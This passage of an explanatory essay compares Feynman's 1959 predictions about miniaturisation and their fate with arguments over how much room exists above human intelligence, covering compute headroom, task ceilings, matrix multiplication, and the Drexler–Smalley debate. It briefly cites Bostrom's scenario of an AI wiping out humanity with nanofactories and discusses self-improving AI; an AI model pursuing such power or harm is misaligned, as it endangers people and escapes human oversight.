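If a civilisation can do what no single person can, as the objection holds, then there is at least that much room above a single person, and a large group of machines might occupy it. But Gray's reply assumes that someone has already built the first Einstein, and it describes a collective superintelligence. It also deals only with knowledge. The stranded engineers lack factories as well as colleagues, and the server rack would lack factories too.

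### How much better could software get?

Intelligence has no standard unit, so Forethought estimates the headroom in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation to produce the same model, effective compute rises tenfold. Forethought estimates that software alone could raise it by about 12 orders of magnitude.

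Forethought estimates that a person does 10^24 FLOP of computation while learning over a lifetime. It puts the training of GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's computations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and its efficiency could improve by that factor.

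There is also room to improve on the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from is poor material. Evolution produced the brain through blind search and could use only biological parts. Forethought cites an estimate from Davidson and Houlden (2025) that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

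The figure of 10^29 FLOP turned out to be far too high for most recent models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more. Using 10^26 instead of 10^29 reduces the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 2, and the total to between 6 and 12.

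The total is smaller only because the starting point has moved, and the ceiling is unchanged. In both versions, the best possible software would learn as much as a person does in a lifetime using between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a single chip would need a little over a day at the cautious estimate of 10^20 FLOP and a tenth of a second at 10^14. A lifetime's learning in a tenth of a second is hard to believe, which counts against the 10^14 estimate. Forethought calls the estimate of the whole range a rough research note.

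Effective compute doesn't measure intelligence either. Six more orders of magnitude would let developers train a model as if they had a million times as many chips, but how much smarter that would make the model again depends on the growth premise.

### Room on single tasks

Many single tasks do have a unit of measurement, and for some of them people can work out the maximum. The room above human performance varies widely, and in checkers there is almost none. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no mind can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. The champion Marion Tinsley came close to that limit, losing fewer than ten games in some forty years of serious play.

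Weather forecasting has a different kind of ceiling. Sotala explains that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and that small initial errors grow with time. If errors double over some fixed period, extending a forecast by that period means halving the initial error. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead therefore takes exponentially more measurements. A smarter forecaster could make better use of the data but could not supply the missing observations.

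Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to human affairs in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in such tasks is unavoidable and that people already do almost as well as is possible.

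Sotala replies to this type of argument that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that humans are near it. He cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Shanteau attributes the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether the forecast was right. Poor human forecasts of politics could therefore mean that politics is unpredictable, or that people get too little feedback to learn it well. Researchers would need an estimate of the limit itself to choose between these explanations, and comparing an AI with a team of people doesn't provide one. On persuasion, Gray notes that an AI could simply hire people, which doesn't require them to act against their interests.

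A computer-checked proof now gives the exact limit on how fast the work must grow for matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two tables with n rows takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969. By 2024 mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. An OpenAI system first found a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and then proved in November 2026 that no method can do better. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the formal proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics step by step, was accepted by two separate checking programs. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,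 and Not 2* (2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows.

For tables with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, going from n^3 to n^2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 32,000. Known methods had already achieved a factor of about 6,000, so only a factor of about five remained. If the exponent had been 2, as many expected, a factor of about 170 would have remained. Before November no known theorem ruled out an exponent of 2, but the Lean-checked proof shows that it was never possible. Cegłowski's premise that much smarter minds may be possible also rests on the lack of a known barrier, so it could turn out to be wrong in the same way.

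The same proof, though, is evidence of a great deal of room in mathematics. The best earlier lower bounds had shown only that multiplication takes at least a constant multiple of n^2 steps, which does not establish an exponent above 2. OpenAI's machine-generated mathematics in October also included results on the Kakeya problem, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and on local smoothing, about how waves spread. Human mathematicians were plainly not close to the limits of their subject. They could follow at least some of the results they had failed to find. Within weeks of the 9/4 method's release, Rafael Pass had published an independent proof of it, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) had explained it for other researchers. A machine could produce such results by thinking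 better than a mathematician, or by thinking in much the same way but searching faster and more widely.

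## What became of Feynman's predictions and what the comparison with nanotechnology shows

Nobody yet knows how much room there is above human intelligence, but Feynman's claims about room at the bottom are nearly 67 years old, and most have had time to turn out right or wrong. He was much better at judging what physics allows than at predicting how or when people would achieve it.

### The two prizes

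Feynman ended the lecture by offering two prizes of $1,000, which he expected someone to claim before long. One was for an electric motor that would fit, apart from its lead-in wires, inside a cube 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) on a side. The Caltech magazine Engineering and Science reported that William McLellan, an engineer, brought one to Feynman's laboratory in November 1960. Many inventors had already shown Feynman motors that were far too big, and he expected another until McLellan took a microscope out of his grocery carton. The motor had 13 parts and weighed 250 micrograms. McLellan had built it in two and a half months of lunch hours with a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Feynman had never got around to setting up the prize, but he sent McLellan a cheque anyway. The motor proved that such a machine was possible, but it did not introduce a new way of making small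 things because McLellan had used existing tools.

The other prize, for shrinking a page of a book 25,000 times so that an electron microscope could read it, went unclaimed until November 1985. Engineering & Science's *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986) describes how Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square 5.9 micrometres across. He scanned a beam of electrons over a thin plastic membrane and dissolved the exposed parts in ethanol. Each dot was about 60 atoms wide. Feynman had proposed writing with electrons, so here he was right about the method too. Newman's apparatus was meant for making computer chips, and he wanted a complicated pattern to test it on. According to his supervisor's letter in Physics Today's *Feynman's incentive prizes*, the US Army paid for the research.

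Feynman was much too optimistic about the date. He imagined telling Caltech's librarian that in ten years her 120,000 volumes would all fit on one library card. Sixteen years after that deadline, writing even a single page that small was still a new achievement.

### Circuits, atoms and faces

Feynman wanted wires 10 to 100 atoms thick and circuits a few thousand angstroms across. According to a 2019 review of the lecture's claims in Optics & Photonics News, the first chips of the "7-nanometre" generation appeared in late 2018. That label is not an exact measurement, but seven nanometres is about 30 atoms, and many transistors now fit in the space Feynman allowed for a circuit. Manufacturers reached this scale by photolithography, in which they project a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer and etch the pattern into it. Feynman had suggested evaporating thin layers of metal and insulator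 on top of one another. Chip makers do deposit thin layers, but they use light to pattern the circuit. By 1983 Feynman knew about photolithography but underestimated it, saying that light could not produce details smaller than about half a micrometre.

Feynman did better with microscopes. In 1959 electron microscopes could resolve about 10 angstroms, and he asked physicists to improve them a hundredfold. In 2018 a team at Cornell University reached 0.39 angstroms, a 25-fold improvement and enough to see atoms clearly. David Muller, who led the team, says microscopists no longer need the lens's field to be symmetrical, a requirement Feynman had questioned.

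Feynman also said that physics does not prevent people from moving things atom by atom. The scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument he had not imagined, made this possible. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM invented it in the early 1980s. It holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap, and the size of the current reveals the atoms underneath. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also of IBM, used one to drag 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's name. The job took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom. At that rate, placing the 10^17 atoms of Feynman's dust-speck library would take seven trillion years. Feynman was right that physics allows people to move atoms, but doing so was not yet a way to manufacture anything.

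Feynman's prediction most relevant to intelligence was that computers with millions of times as many elements "could make judgments". An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, while the largest transistor computers of 1959 had tens of thousands. Even an ordinary phone can now recognise faces, which was Feynman's example. But the extra transistors did not produce this ability by themselves, since a neural network cannot recognise anyone until it is trained. Programmers began working on face recognition in the 1960s, but the field took off only in the 1990s. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski attributes the success of AI up to 2016 to training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data.

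Comparing the number of parts with the brain's was also a poor guide to how many are needed to recognise a face. A phone can do it with a processor that has roughly 20 billion transistors, while the brain has about 20,000 times as many synapses, although training the network takes bigger computers. Feynman's other prediction, that machines would find better methods of calculation than people gave them, has also come true. For example, an OpenAI system found the 9/4 method for multiplying matrices in 2026. But Feynman did not mention that somebody would first have to work out how a machine could learn from experience.

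### The hands that build smaller hands

Feynman's most elaborate proposal was a method for making tiny machines. Workers in nuclear plants handled radioactive material with mechanical hands that copied the movements of levers some distance away. Feynman wanted an electric version with hands a quarter of the normal size. An operator would use them to build a quarter-size lathe, quarter-size tools and another set of hands one-sixteenth of the normal size. Six such steps reach a scale of 1/4,096, close to the 1/4,000 at which Feynman calculated a car would be a millimetre long.

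At every step, each set of hands would make ten copies of the next, smaller set, all wired to the same levers. Six steps would give a million sets, and more copying at the final size would give the "billion tiny factories" that Feynman wanted. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 per cent of the metal in one full-size lathe, because each would have only (1/4,000)³ of its volume.

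Feynman saw that the main difficulty was precision. The same wobble from a loose joint matters more when the part is smaller. Unless the operator stopped at each scale to grind the screws and surfaces accurately, the errors would build up until the smallest hands shook too much to be useful. Small parts also stick together through molecular attraction, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not fall off.

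Tiny machines with moving parts appeared in the mid-1980s, but engineers made them with chip-making techniques, not with Feynman's mechanical hands. The American Physical Society's *Tiny Machines* describes how lithography and etching produce such parts already in place, so they need no assembly. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 4* objects that this is no substitute for Feynman's route, because lithography cannot grind and polish parts to the precision he thought necessary. In a 1983 talk that Toumey quotes, Feynman himself doubted that the hands were "a sensible technique" and pointed out that existing technology could make thousands of tiny motors at once. In 2008 Toumey was still asking whether anyone had tried to build the series of ever-smaller hands.

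### Did the lecture cause nanotechnology?

Many histories of nanotechnology say that the predictions in Feynman's lecture came true because people set out to fulfil them. Toumey tested this claim. He chose three developments that most people in the field would call crucial: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the atomic force microscope (which feels a surface with a fine tip) and Eigler and Schweizer's arrangement of atoms. He counted how often scientific papers had cited the lecture, and asked leading scientists whether it had influenced them. Eight replied: Binnig, Rohrer, Eigler and Calvin Quate, who had worked on the three developments, and Chad Mirkin, James Tour, George Whitesides and Stan Williams, who were prominent elsewhere in the field.

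Toumey compared three ways of reading Feynman. If he was an apostle, later scientists deliberately carried out his plan. If he was like Gregor Mendel, he saw something first, but others rediscovered it independently, as geneticists did with Mendel's laws of inheritance. If he was like Nostradamus, his words were vague enough for readers to find almost any later event in them.

The lecture received three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. It did not reach ten in a single year until 1992, after all three developments. Rohrer wrote that it had influenced the microscope "not whatsoever", and that he and Binnig had not heard of it until their invention was widely accepted. Eigler had read it years before he moved any atoms, but said it had not affected the technical side of his work. The others also denied any direct influence, and Tour had never read it. Toumey concluded that Feynman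 is best compared to Mendel. The apostle reading fits only a few people, and Toumey suspects that people in a young science wanted a famous founder.

A reader at Caltech complained to Toumey that citations miss influence through conversation, and Toumey agreed that some influence there must have escaped his count. His choice of cases also favours a history centred on instruments. Still, the inventors' accounts match the citation record, and the patents for the two microscopes do not mention Feynman either. Rohrer attributed the progress of miniaturization to the needs of the data-processing industry. The lecture correctly described how much room there was for miniaturization, but for two decades other people made the progress for their own reasons.

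### Drexler, Smalley and the short list

The clearest exception is Eric Drexler, who had begun developing his own ideas before he came across the lecture in 1979. He cited it in the first sentence of his 1981 paper on molecular engineering. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he proposed "assemblers", machines that would build products, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He now calls this molecular manufacturing. Drexler said that citing Feynman let him tell sceptics, "Hey, argue with him!" (quoted in The New Atlantis, 2009). But Feynman had argued only that physics lets people position atoms, not that the atoms would then form the intended bonds, which depends on chemistry.

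Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought an assembler could not control chemical reactions atom by atom. In 2001, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, he granted that there is plenty of room at the bottom and added, "But there's not that much room". He argued that an assembler would need a finger for every atom in the reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms.

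Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, presents the letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. A machine would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen site, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, don't need fingers either. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that nothing in biology can make a crystal of silicon, copper or steel.

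Drexler said that he meant dry factories, with conveyors in place of liquid. The machinery would control which molecules came into contact, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably might make up "a very, very short list".

The disagreement is about how long that list is, and in 2003 neither man had an experiment that could settle it. The ribosome shows that molecular machinery can build to a plan, but it makes only proteins, and only in water. The New Atlantis judged soon afterwards that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Eigler told Toumey that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions were wrong or worse. Drexler's best reply was Smalley's own rule that a scientist who calls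 something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible is probably wrong.

Experiments on the list have now begun. Most come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose collaborators include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the work to more than twenty years of theory by Freitas and Merkle. In August 2025 the company published its first experimental paper on molecular tools. Somewhereville, a site run by one of the company's scientists, reports in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that each tool presents a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest useful building block.

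That December the company's researchers described a new form of the scanning tunnelling microscope, in which the molecular tools sit on a surface and the microscope brings the workpiece to them (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported using this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). A month later *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it.

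These results show that mechanical positioning can produce an intended reaction without enzymes or water. They count against Smalley's claim that a dry machine would need something very much like an enzyme, but not yet against his short list. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* lists removals of hydrogen, carbon and silicon, and additions of carbon pairs. Nobody has built an assembler in the forty-five years since Drexler's first paper.

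### How far the comparison with intelligence goes

The argument for room above human intelligence starts the same way as Feynman's. No known law of physics forbids much smaller machines or much smarter minds. Feynman's argument has a living proof of concept in cells, which store information and build things at the molecular scale, and the argument about intelligence has one in brains.

DNA already stores information at close to the smallest possible scale, so Feynman was asking people to match something that existed in nature. Even so, the cell's example doesn't extend to every kind of machine, as Smalley pointed out about silicon and steel. The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but nature provides no example of intelligence above that level, where the claimed room lies. The brain is therefore much stronger evidence that machines can match people than that they can go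 far beyond them.

Both arguments also rely on a tool that makes better tools. Feynman proposed hands that build smaller hands, and the case for superintelligence relies on an AI that improves itself. MIRI replied to Cegłowski that people already use computer chips to design better chips, and that by 2017 they were starting to use machine learning to improve machine learning. So the AI loop has begun, while Feynman's never did, but his worry about precision may still apply to AI. The operator of a tiny lathe can measure a screw and correct it before going on to the next size. An AI that alters itself also needs a way to tell whether the change was an improvement, and without a unit of intelligence it has to rely on tests of particular abilities. Errors need not build up if a test is exact, as with a computer-checked proof, but they could if it is loose.

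The biggest difference is that Feynman knew where the bottom was. Matter is made of atoms and length has a unit, so he could calculate how far writing could shrink, and later engineers could measure their progress. Intelligence has no known top and no unit, so nobody can do the same calculation. The hardware part of the case for superintelligence does resemble Feynman's, because physicists can say how far present chips are from a known limit.

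Even with those advantages, knowing how much room there was did little to help Feynman predict how or when it would be used. His idea of using mechanical hands to build smaller hands led nowhere, his date for fitting a library on a card was far too early, and light proved more useful than he expected. Anyone who argues from physics that there is room for better minds should expect to be no better at predicting how or when they will be built.

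His success is also weak evidence that other claims of this kind will come true, because people remember his lecture for having turned out well, and nobody keeps count of the things physics allows that never happened. Expert doubt was weak evidence too. Toumey recounts that in 1969 Freiser and Marcus called speculation about packing parts at the atomic scale and storing data in single atoms "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned". Chip makers have since got most of the way to atomic-scale packing, while single-atom storage has been achieved only in laboratories.

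### Nanotechnology and alchemy in Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski brings up nanotechnology but does not use Feynman's record. Under the heading "Transhuman Voodoo", he lists nanotechnology first among the odd beliefs he thinks come with the idea of superintelligence, followed by immortality and the colonisation of the galaxy. Bostrom does connect the two in at least one scenario, which Cegłowski quotes, where an AI wipes out humanity with "nanofactories".

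MIRI replies that such beliefs often occur together but are separate, so a person can think that AI is dangerous and that molecular nanotechnology is unfeasible. This is logically correct. A failure of Drexler's programme would be no evidence about how smart a mind can be, though it would remove one way for a smart mind to gain power quickly. MIRI also expects AI to speed up any technology in which thinking is the main obstacle. It is not clear that molecular manufacturing is one of these. Freitas and Merkle had decades of theory to draw on, yet the work in the December 2025 paper still required sixty authors and a new kind of microscope.

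On Idle Words, Cegłowski compares people who theorise about superintelligence to the alchemists of the seventeenth century. He defends the alchemists as careful experimenters who rightly believed that matter consists of tiny particles and that one metal can be turned into another. But their instruments were too imprecise to show that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, and mercury misled them because it seemed important as a liquid metal. The gold that physicists can make from other metals is radioactive, he says, and the important use of transmutation turned out to be making a new metal for bombs. He thinks that superintelligence theorists understand the mind about as well as alchemists understood matter, and that consciousness is one of the clues they cannot yet interpret.

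MIRI answers that some mysteries are probably irrelevant, and that engineers may not need to understand consciousness to build a machine that solves problems. Face recognition supports this on a small scale, since it arrived without a theory of how the mind works. Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy is still better than the one with Feynman for claims about how high intelligence can go. Feynman had a sound theory of atoms when he spoke, while the alchemists were right that lead could be turned into gold but had no theory to explain why. No furnace could have done it, because chemical reactions rearrange only an atom's electrons, and whether an atom is gold depends on its nucleus. Unlike the alchemists, AI researchers can measure their progress by testing whether each new system solves more problems than the last.
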